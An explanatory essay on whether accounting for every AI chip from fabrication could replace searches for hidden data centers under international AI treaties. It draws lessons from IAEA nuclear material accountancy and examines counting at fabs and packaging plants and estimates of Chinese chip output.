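# Whether tracking every AI chip from fabrication makes searching for hidden data centers unnecessary

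## What chip accounting claims to replace

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Training builds a model by running vast amounts of data through it, and for the most capable models it uses thousands of specialised processors for months. Such an agreement needs inspectors, who can only watch the data centers they know about. Chip accounting is a proposal for detecting the others. An international body would keep a record of every AI chip from the factory to its destruction, and a secret data center would show up as recorded chips that nobody can find.

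*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full treaty text, which shows what inspectors would have to enforce. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 processors outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover fairly small owners.

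If two governments sign an agreement, declare their data centers and let inspectors in, each can learn a good deal about what the other does at the declared sites, but not whether the other has left a site off its list. Scher and colleagues think that an agreement without mutual confidence on this point could collapse from suspicion alone, even if both sides were honest. Better instruments at the declared sites would not help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, describes a way to log all the traffic that enters and leaves a data center, but treats undeclared computing as outside its scope. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, call undeclared data centers "dark compute" and consider detecting them a critical challenge for any agreement.

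In arms control, a declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state accurately describes ten data centers but owns an eleventh, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could visit the ten declared sites every day for years without discovering the other one.

The obvious way to test completeness is to search for undeclared data centers. A broad-area search covers a whole territory without any particular suspicion, using satellites or electricity records, for example. A cued search starts from a lead, such as an informant's report about a certain warehouse. Chip accounting tests completeness by counting chips instead. If inspectors know how many chips a state should have and can locate all of them, none are left over to fill an undeclared site.

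### The accounting identity

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centers, and the H100 is the usual example. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Because chip models differ in speed, researchers measure their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one H100, so fifty chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 amount to 100 H100e.

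Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry to which chipmakers, fabs and suppliers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Auditors would check the reports, sometimes without notice, creating an audit trail from fabrication to deployment. The registry resembles the accounting inspectors do for uranium and plutonium, but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, chips give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

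Whatever form the registry takes, the arithmetic behind it is the same:

expected stock = opening stock + production − verified destruction

discrepancy = expected stock − chips found

The opening stock is the number of chips that already existed when the accounting began. If a state starts with 1,000 chips, its fabs make 500 more, and inspectors watch it destroy 100, the expected stock is 1,000 + 500 − 100 = 1,400. If the inspectors then count 1,350 chips at the declared sites, the discrepancy is 50.

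Inspectors can tell from the 50-chip discrepancy that something is wrong, but not what happened or where the chips are. They may be in a secret data center, a thief may have taken them, or a clerk may have entered a shipment twice. Inspectors still have to search, though they now have a reason to and a rough idea of how many chips to look for. Even when accounting works as intended, then, it can replace at most the broad-area search, and it creates work for the cued search.

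Inspectors also need to verify that chips reported as destroyed really were. Suppose the state destroys 100 chips but reports 150, and the inspectors accept the report without checking. The expected stock falls to 1,350, and the inspectors count 1,350 chips, so the records match even though the state has hidden another 50. Scher and colleagues also worry that owners might repair broken chips and use them somewhere unmonitored. They suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that officials can certify their destruction.

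### Recorded and never-recorded chips

The dispute over whether accounting can replace search centers on chips that were never recorded. In the same example, suppose the state also held 200 unreported chips on the first day, so that its true opening stock was 1,200 but the record shows 1,000. The expected stock omits those 200 chips, and so does the inspectors' count, because the chips are at a site the inspectors don't know about. Comparing the two figures therefore does not reveal them.

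| What the state does | Expected stock | Chips found | Discrepancy | Chips actually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverts 50 recorded chips | 1,400 | 1,350 | 50 | 50 |
| Keeps 200 chips it never reported | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 | 200 |
| Does both | 1,400 | 1,350 | 50 | 250 |
| Falsely reports 50 chips destroyed, and inspectors accept it | 1,350 | 1,350 | 0 | 50 |

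If a state diverts D recorded chips and holds U chips that never entered the record, it hides D + U chips. Even if inspectors otherwise count without error, the discrepancy between the record and their count is only D. More inspectors and more frequent visits make the measurement of D more exact, but the count still misses U.

A state that has both new, recorded chips and old, unrecorded ones could also replace 50 of the new chips in a declared data center with 50 of the old ones. The total would still match the record, but the state would have hidden its faster chips. Inspectors can block this swap by checking each chip's identity as well as the total, provided the chips carry identifiers that are hard to forge.

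Chips can be missing from the record for several reasons. An owner may not have declared chips bought before the agreement. A fab may leave part of its output unreported, or may not be part of the system at all. The definition of an AI chip may also be too narrow. If someone learned to pool large numbers of gaming processors for a training run, a registry of data-center chips would not include them.

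Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic that sales records, which inspectors could compare with owners' declarations, would keep U small. They argue that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, partly agree. They expect a census of existing chips to reach very high coverage easily, since a small number of multinational companies hold most of them and export controls already require those companies to keep records. But they doubt that a census could prove the absence of a secret government data center, because a government may be able to make companies under its jurisdiction falsify their records. The two views are compatible, since the disagreement is about which adversary to consider. A census can account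 for nearly all privately held chips and still miss the ones a government has deliberately hidden, which are the chips the other side fears.

### How far accounting can stand in for search

Most researchers who have taken a position on this question hedge it. The best-known statement in favour of accounting is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which recommends tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

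Much of Scher and Thiergart's case for chip accounting is an argument against search. A large training run no longer has to happen in one place, because developers are learning to spread it over distant sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among twenty data centers of 5,000 each. They think a state could probably hide each site, and they argue that a state set on violating the agreement would pay for the split even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. They also think data centers are the wrong thing to look for. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would mostly visit buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow, with fewer than twenty fabs that matter.

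Scher and Thiergart write that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Chip accounting is meant to prevent states from having unrecorded chips, and it plausibly could for chips that leave a monitored fab after the agreement starts. This is harder for existing chips, which Scher and Thiergart would locate by self-reporting and physical inspection and then keep under watch, so the record begins with what each state chooses to report. A state that splits unrecorded chips into clusters of 5,000 would escape the accounts and, by their estimate, quite possibly the search as well. They would still keep the search, saying that in practice monitoring should cover both chips and data centers, with chips as the more reliable of the two.

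*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives chip accounting a more modest role. It divides verification into separate tasks, one of which is to establish that no state has an undeclared cluster of thousands of high-end chips. A violator will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. One way to rule out large undeclared clusters is to verify the chain of custody, the record of who held each chip and where. Inspectors would randomly sample chips and confirm their locations and owners from manufacture to destruction.

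Baker and colleagues want several such methods, each able to rule out hidden clusters without the others:

- chips or servers that refuse to run prohibited work and resist tampering
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They would use conventional search methods, such as satellite images and inspections of suspect sites, only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They argue that chain-of-custody checks and whistleblowers could still work if a violator split its chips among small clusters.

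Fewer overlapping safeguards cover old chips than new ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge for chain of custody, although they think inspectors could perhaps trace many of them after the fact. Designing chips to refuse prohibited work doesn't solve the problem either, since an ordinary H100 sold years earlier has no such lock. Someone may first have to find older clusters to bring them under the scheme, and Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers, intelligence and satellite images to do this. The technical methods therefore tend to fail together for a chip that was never recorded, which leaves inspectors relying on people, such as a technician who installs servers in a secret building and can report it whether or not the chips were ever in a registry. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, since it depends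 on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) come closest to claiming that accounting makes search unnecessary. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they divide the work into preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing all new chips under control, and detecting hidden capacity, meaning existing chips outside the system. They write that if states bring all new chips under control, detection is "needed only at agreement entry", because nothing can leak into unmonitored channels afterwards. Yet they conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the problem that determines whether verification succeeds. If inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they monitor only the computing that states choose to show them.

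The two statements are compatible, because control over new chips stops the hidden stock from growing, but only detection can reduce the stock that exists on the first day. "Only at agreement entry" describes when the search is needed and leaves open whether it will succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves doubt that it would find every site a state had deliberately concealed. If the search misses a cluster, the accounts will not reveal it later. The cluster remains a concern until its chips fail or become too slow to matter, or until someone discloses it.

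The condition about new chips also has to hold for as long as the agreement lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten think it can, because today's supply chain is concentrated, and they point out that in the worst case states could halt production altogether. But they analyze only technical feasibility. They assume that states implement the controls successfully, and they do not model how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing them at home. If fabs failed to record some chips in the fifth year of an agreement, those chips would add to the stock that was never recorded, and the search for hidden data centers would have to start again.

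## How nuclear material accountancy works and why inspectors still search

Proposals for chip accounting borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has monitored civilian uranium and plutonium for more than half a century. Until the early 1990s, its inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. Since then, they have also looked for material and sites that states had not declared.

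The IAEA focused on declared material early on, although it was not legally limited to it. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Such an agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including material the state has not declared, according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. But accountancy checks entries in a state's records, and undeclared material has no entry.

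### Closing a material balance

The plant's operator does most of the accounting. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas. It must be possible to measure whatever enters or leaves each area, and to measure the area's contents when necessary.

For each area the operator keeps a running total called the book inventory. It starts from the last full measurement, adds what has arrived or what the plant has produced, and subtracts what has left. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures everything in the area again, which gives the physical inventory. The gap between the two figures is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

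MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its book inventory is 520 kg. If the operator then finds 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. The discrepancy in chip accounting is calculated the same way.

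Inspectors check the operator's numbers independently. They compare the plant's records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA, match shipments from one plant with receipts at another, and weigh or analyze a random sample of containers. They also use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has opened or moved a container since their last visit.

Plutonium in a processing plant takes the form of liquids, powders and scrap, so the operator has to measure it, and every measurement has some error. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the standard error of MUF is

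σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²)

where each σ on the right is the standard error of one term. Whether a MUF of 3 kg matters depends on this number. If σMUF is 4 kg, an honest plant will often appear to have lost or gained 3 kg. If σMUF is 0.5 kg, a 3 kg loss is six standard errors from zero, and someone has to explain it.

Inspectors decide in advance how large the MUF must be before they treat it as evidence of a loss, typically two or three times its standard error (σMUF). Lowering this threshold lets them detect more real losses but causes more false alarms. The IAEA keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. Once that probability is fixed, the chance of detecting a theft of a given size depends on σMUF. Repeated measurements reduce random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads half a percent too high.

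A state that wants to steal from its own plant can exploit this uncertainty. It can keep accurate records and remove an amount small enough to pass for measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. Or it can falsify the records so that they still balance, in which case inspectors can detect the theft only by measuring a container that holds less than the records state. The IAEA glossary calls this diversion into D, the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'. A state could also borrow material from another plant during an inspection, so that inspectors count the same material twice. To prevent this, the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once.

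### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The smallest loss that inspectors need to detect depends on what someone could make with the missing material. The IAEA therefore defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that someone could build a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for unavoidable losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass.

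Inspectors also have to notice the loss in time to respond. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set timeliness goals that roughly follow how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
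| Highly enriched uranium, not in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, including any secret plant. If the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it can accept longer detection times. The deadlines for accounting at declared plants therefore depend partly on whether the IAEA thinks the state has undeclared ones.

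### A bomb's worth of plutonium inside the error

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, and large ones handle so much plutonium that even a small percentage error in measuring it is a large amount. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. One significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is about 0.1 percent of the plutonium that would pass through it annually, while the measurement error is around 1 percent.

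Miller's figures imply an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium, so a 1 percent standard error is about 75 kg, or more than nine significant quantities. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, inspectors would set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 123 kg. For a 95 percent chance of setting it off, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher. The smallest loss they could reliably detect is therefore

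2 × 1.645 × σMUF = 3.29 × σMUF ≈ 246 kg

which is more than thirty significant quantities. On the same assumptions, a theft of exactly 8 kg would raise the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing. The annual balance would tell inspectors almost nothing about a theft of that size.

Taking inventory more often makes smaller losses detectable. If the error stayed at 1 percent of the plutonium processed between inventories, a monthly balance would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 20 kg. But a thief could take a little each month, and systematic errors would still accumulate over the year. To reliably detect a loss of 8 kg from an annual balance, the plant would need to measure its plutonium about thirty times more accurately.

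The IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists 1 percent as the expected uncertainty for a plutonium reprocessing plant, compared with 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 25 percent for waste storage. These values date from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and checks of the plant's layout alongside material unaccounted for (MUF). Lyman, a critic of the industry, points out that the IAEA once set a weaker goal for large plants because it knew it could not meet the 8 kg goal, and later dropped the weaker goal too.

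Some large discrepancies have taken years to resolve. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Plutonium powder was sticking to the inside of the equipment, but measurements of it there had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity had gone missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator agreed only after the dispute became public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in late 1996 it reported that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

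A reprocessing plant on the same site had a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, almost 3 percent of what it had supposedly received since 1977. Japan later attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely.

A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounts showed signs of the leak before any of its safety instruments did, but only eight months after it began. Accountancy can therefore reveal a loss that other systems have missed, though perhaps too late to meet a one-month deadline.

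### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

The IAEA started looking for undeclared sites mainly because of what it learned in three countries between 1991 and 1993, not because its measurements were imprecise. The problem in those countries was what had been entered in the accounts.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material, which was mostly research reactor fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, including plants that Iraq had never declared. The accounts for the declared fuel had given no sign of the program, and even perfect measurements of that fuel would not have revealed it, because the accounts did not cover the program's production.

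*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led policymakers to strengthen verification considerably. Baker finds that the older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though the weapons programs involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

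In North Korea the accounts did reveal a problem. In 1992 the government reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about fourteen years, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several operations over several years, and the waste did not match the plutonium that was supposed to have come from it.

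The inspectors could infer that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it reported, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. To find out, they wanted to examine two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste. If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it has the right to request a special inspection, which can include places inspectors don't routinely visit. It requested one in February 1993. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. The discrepancy gave inspectors good grounds for a cued search, but they still needed the state's permission to carry it out.

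When South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, inspectors had no earlier balance against which to check its opening inventory, because the country had been enriching uranium for years at a plant outside the IAEA's accounts. They used the plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared this with what the government had declared. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors then examined the weapons program as well.

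The IAEA eventually found no indication that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete, though it acknowledged that completeness is hard to verify in a country with a long nuclear history. An uncertain production estimate cannot rule out a small hidden stock. South Africa had also given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so it opened its records and let inspectors talk to its staff, whereas a government that had kept a few weapons would have had reason to alter its records before opening them.

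### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a program to improve its ability to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures, such as taking environmental samples at sites inspectors were already visiting, needed no new legal authority. Others required states to grant additional rights, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement for this purpose, the Additional Protocol.

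According to the IAEA, a state with an Additional Protocol must report its nuclear research, uranium mines, buildings on nuclear sites, manufacture of nuclear-related equipment and certain exports, in addition to its stocks of nuclear material. This makes a secret program harder to hide, because the state's supporting industry would also have to match its declaration. Inspectors can also visit more places, under a right called complementary access.

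In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths and send them to laboratories, which can identify the isotopes in individual particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. If a state says it has enriched uranium only to 4 percent, it would have to explain a particle enriched to 60 percent. Traces can reveal past activities as well as current ones, so removing the equipment before an inspection may not hide what was done there.

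Most of this is closer to a cued search than to a broad-area search. Baker describes inspectors combining voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own more limited information, and investigating a site once they suspect it. Inspectors also study satellite images, trade data and scientific publications. The Protocol allows environmental sampling over a wide area, but only after the IAEA's Board of Governors approves the method and the procedures.

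A state with an Additional Protocol can receive what the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, that all of its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, by the end of 2020 the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 72 of the 131 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For the other 59, and for 44 states without a Protocol, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. So for 103 of the 175 states, it had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared material.

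The IAEA can reduce its accounting checks at some of a state's declared plants once it has drawn the "broader conclusion" for that state, which requires looking for undeclared nuclear activity and finding no sign of any. Replacing search with chip accounting would reverse this by relaxing the search because the accounts balance, and the nuclear system offers little precedent for that.

The search has limits too. Lyman reports that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the Protocol's extra authority was not enough to ensure that inspectors would discover all undeclared activities. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, but there have been few known attempts to cheat it, and an undetected violation would not appear in its record.

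### Which lessons carry over to chips

The Rokkasho problem largely disappears with chips, because inspectors can count them. The closest nuclear equivalent is a reactor or a fuel store, where the material stays in sealed, identifiable fuel assemblies. The IAEA expects the MUF at such a facility to be zero and investigates any other result, so a thief cannot hide a loss in σMUF. Clerks still enter wrong numbers, but inspectors can correct a wrong serial number by looking at the chip, whereas they cannot determine the weight of plutonium in a pipe by looking at it.

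Countable items also make inspections cheaper, because inspectors can check a random sample. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D the number of missing or fake ones that inspectors want to detect, and β the probability they accept of missing all of them. Suppose a data center reports 100,000 chips, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of noticing if 1,000 are missing or fake. They need to check 230 chips, assuming they recognize a fake when they see one. If the same 1,000 were spread through a stock of a million, they would need to check 2,300, which is still manageable.

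Advanced chips are also harder than enriched uranium to produce outside the accounts. Iraq could build its own enrichment plants and feed them with uranium that was not in the accounts, but a state that wanted to make advanced chips secretly would need a fab, and very few exist.

Errors in the opening stock also matter less over time for chips than for nuclear material. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram of highly enriched uranium missing from South Africa's first declaration would still be usable today. Hidden chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, though an agreement might slow the improvement of new chips and so keep hidden ones competitive for longer.

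The lack of physical traces makes both searching and accounting harder for chips. Searchers cannot swipe a wall to find out whether an empty building once held H100s. Accountants also have no equivalent of what inspectors did in North Korea, where a sample of declared plutonium contradicted the government's account of how it had been made. An H100 at a declared site contains no evidence of how many others its owner bought. To learn that, inspectors need records kept by someone else, such as the manufacturer, or they have to find the other chips. If the manufacturer's records are incomplete or controlled by the same government, the case for searching is stronger than it was for plutonium.

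The scale of the chip trade is another reason to keep searching for hidden data centers. States must notify the IAEA before significant exports of nuclear material, and the IAEA matches reported shipments with reported receipts. Chips are made in the millions and pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies, so there are many more transfers to record and more chances to lose track of them. Baker still roughly calculates that inspecting the chips used for large-scale AI development would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, assuming that the rules cover only data centers and that nobody can get around them with ordinary consumer chips.

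A state can also return chips after misusing them, whereas plutonium in a hidden bomb is missing from the declared stock for as long as the bomb exists. A chip can leave a declared site after the January count, spend six months training a prohibited model somewhere else, and be back in its rack before the next January. The state would keep the model, and the annual balance would show no discrepancy. Chips also don't need weeks of conversion before use, so the IAEA's timeliness goals, which are based on conversion time, are a poor guide. To rule out temporary diversion from the accounts alone, inspectors would have to track the chips between counts with seals, cameras or frequent unannounced checks.

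## Counting chips at the fab

Production looks like the easiest term in the accounting identity to measure. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, and every chip passes through several factories, so inspectors get several chances to count it. But chipmakers discard a large share of the chips they start, and outsiders rarely know how large, so an operator could hide working chips by reporting them as rejects.

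### From wafer to finished chip

A fab prints many copies of one circuit, called dies, onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. The chipmaker tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and rejects the dies that don't work. The share that works is the yield. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates chip production from company reports and industry data, puts typical yields for advanced processors at 50 to 85 percent. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect, and the dies in AI chips are among the largest.

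A working die must be packaged with memory before it becomes an AI chip. Large AI models need to move data in and out of the processor very quickly, so the chip uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory dies. A packaging plant mounts the logic die, which does the calculating, next to several HBM stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The usual method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Packaging fails much less often than fabrication. The established version of CoWoS succeeds 95 to 99 percent of the time, but a failure wastes both the die and the memory.

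Inspectors could count at each of these steps:

| Stage | What inspectors could count | Innocent reasons for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started and finished | Broken or scrapped wafers |
| Die testing | Working dies and rejects | Low yield |
| Memory production | HBM stacks made and shipped | Stacks still in storage |
| Packaging | Dies and stacks going in, packages coming out | Failed packages |
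| Final testing | Working chips, with their serial numbers | Failed chips |

### How the counts check one another

The counts have to agree, because a given number of finished chips requires a certain number of wafers. Adapted from the formula Epoch AI uses, the relation is

wafers = (chips × dies per chip) ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a fab finishes 1,000 wafers with 80 dies on each, and 60 percent of the dies work. That gives 48,000 working dies. If each chip needs two dies and eight HBM stacks, the packaging plant can assemble 24,000 packages using 192,000 stacks. At a packaging yield of 95 percent, the plant produces 22,800 finished chips.

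Suppose the operator reports only 20,000 chips and secretly keeps another 2,800. If inspectors have counted only the wafers, the operator can explain the difference by claiming a die yield of about 53 percent instead of 60, which is believable. But 20,000 chips would have used only about 168,000 HBM stacks, and the memory supplier shipped 192,000. The operator also has to account for the other 24,000 stacks, perhaps by falsifying the packaging yield or persuading the memory supplier to lie.

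Inspectors also have to compare each batch of finished chips with the batch of wafers it came from. Epoch AI assumes that a fab finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks (range eight to fourteen) before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. In a growing industry, an inspector who compared this quarter's wafers with this quarter's finished chips would find too few chips even if nobody had hidden any.

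Sales figures are a poor substitute for a count at the factory because they leave out unsold chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had made 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips for China that it could not sell after the United States restricted exports in April 2025. At the end of that year, Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock.

Estimates from public data are also imprecise, even for TSMC, which publishes its revenue for each generation of chips every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an assumed price per wafer. Its quarterly estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, a difference of about 93,000 wafers over the year. Most 3-nanometer wafers hold processors for phones and computers, but the disagreement shows how much more precise an inspector's count at the end of the production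 line would be.

### The argument from concentration

TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company can match its advanced packaging in both scale and yield. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. There are so few factories that inspectors could plausibly be stationed at all of them.

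AI chips are easier to track by counting memory and packaging than by counting wafers. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. A wafer count therefore mixes AI chips with a much larger number of other processors. If an operator printed AI dies on 1 percent of the other wafers and labeled them as phone processors, it would raise the output of AI dies by about 7 percent. Phone processors don't use HBM, so counts of memory and packaging would be more likely to reveal the extra AI dies.

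Memory has also been scarce, which makes it harder to divert unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM, with a shortage likely to last through 2027. Suppliers have good reason to track where their HBM stacks go while buyers are competing for them, but a surplus would weaken this check.

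Chip production is concentrated in a few companies, but inspectors need permission from governments. Most advanced AI dies are made in Taiwan, which many states don't recognize and which probably couldn't sign a treaty in the ordinary way. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version of the treaty by Scher and colleagues, suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

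### The production article in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Under Article VI, which covers production, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. They would also monitor logic fabs, HBM plants and key inputs such as EUV machines.

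Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they can monitor it. Inspectors would not need to estimate how many it makes, because the permitted number would be zero, and a single new AI chip from the plant would be evidence of a violation.

Under Article VI, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the treaty's technical body tracking each transfer. Selling chipmaking equipment, however, would require consensus in the treaty's executive council. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Chips usually last only a few years, but a fab can keep making new ones. The council could also limit annual production so that no state accumulates a large surplus before withdrawing.

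Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would be less effective at a fab, because a worker could carry hundreds of dies in a small box. Scher and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell what a chip can do from its outward appearance. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip, and the monitoring methods, to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. In the meantime, they suggest looking for large amounts of HBM and for circuits specialized in multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

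Scher and colleagues think that monitoring existing production is "quite feasible", though they acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. If monitoring proved infeasible, states could ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that only other kinds of chips were being made there.

### What outsiders know about Chinese output

The argument from concentration is weakest for China, which has its own logic fabs, memory makers and packaging companies. Neither the United States nor China would simply accept the other's production figures. No inspectors count chips in Chinese fabs today, so outside estimates give a rough idea of how much a foreign government could learn without inspectors.

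SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend processors, the most important Chinese AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. "Advanced" here means the 7-nanometer generation or better. TSMC makes Nvidia's current chips with newer technology than 7-nanometer. Huawei was also equipping its own fabs.

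Their estimates of Ascend output differ greatly from another figure in circulation, and depend heavily on how much HBM Huawei can get:

| Estimate | Year | Ascend processors |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure that Patel and colleagues reject | 2025 | 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were no constraint | 2025 | 1,175,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, forecast using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 |
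| Patel and colleagues, forecast if HBM were no constraint | 2026 | More than 5 million |

The two figures for actual output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Other estimates are closer to the higher one. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses Epoch AI's data to count about 1.25 million chips since the start of 2024, made up of 600,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Patel and colleagues' totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 1.31 million, which is within 5 percent of that count. The agreement is reassuring, although both may rely on some of the same industry data.

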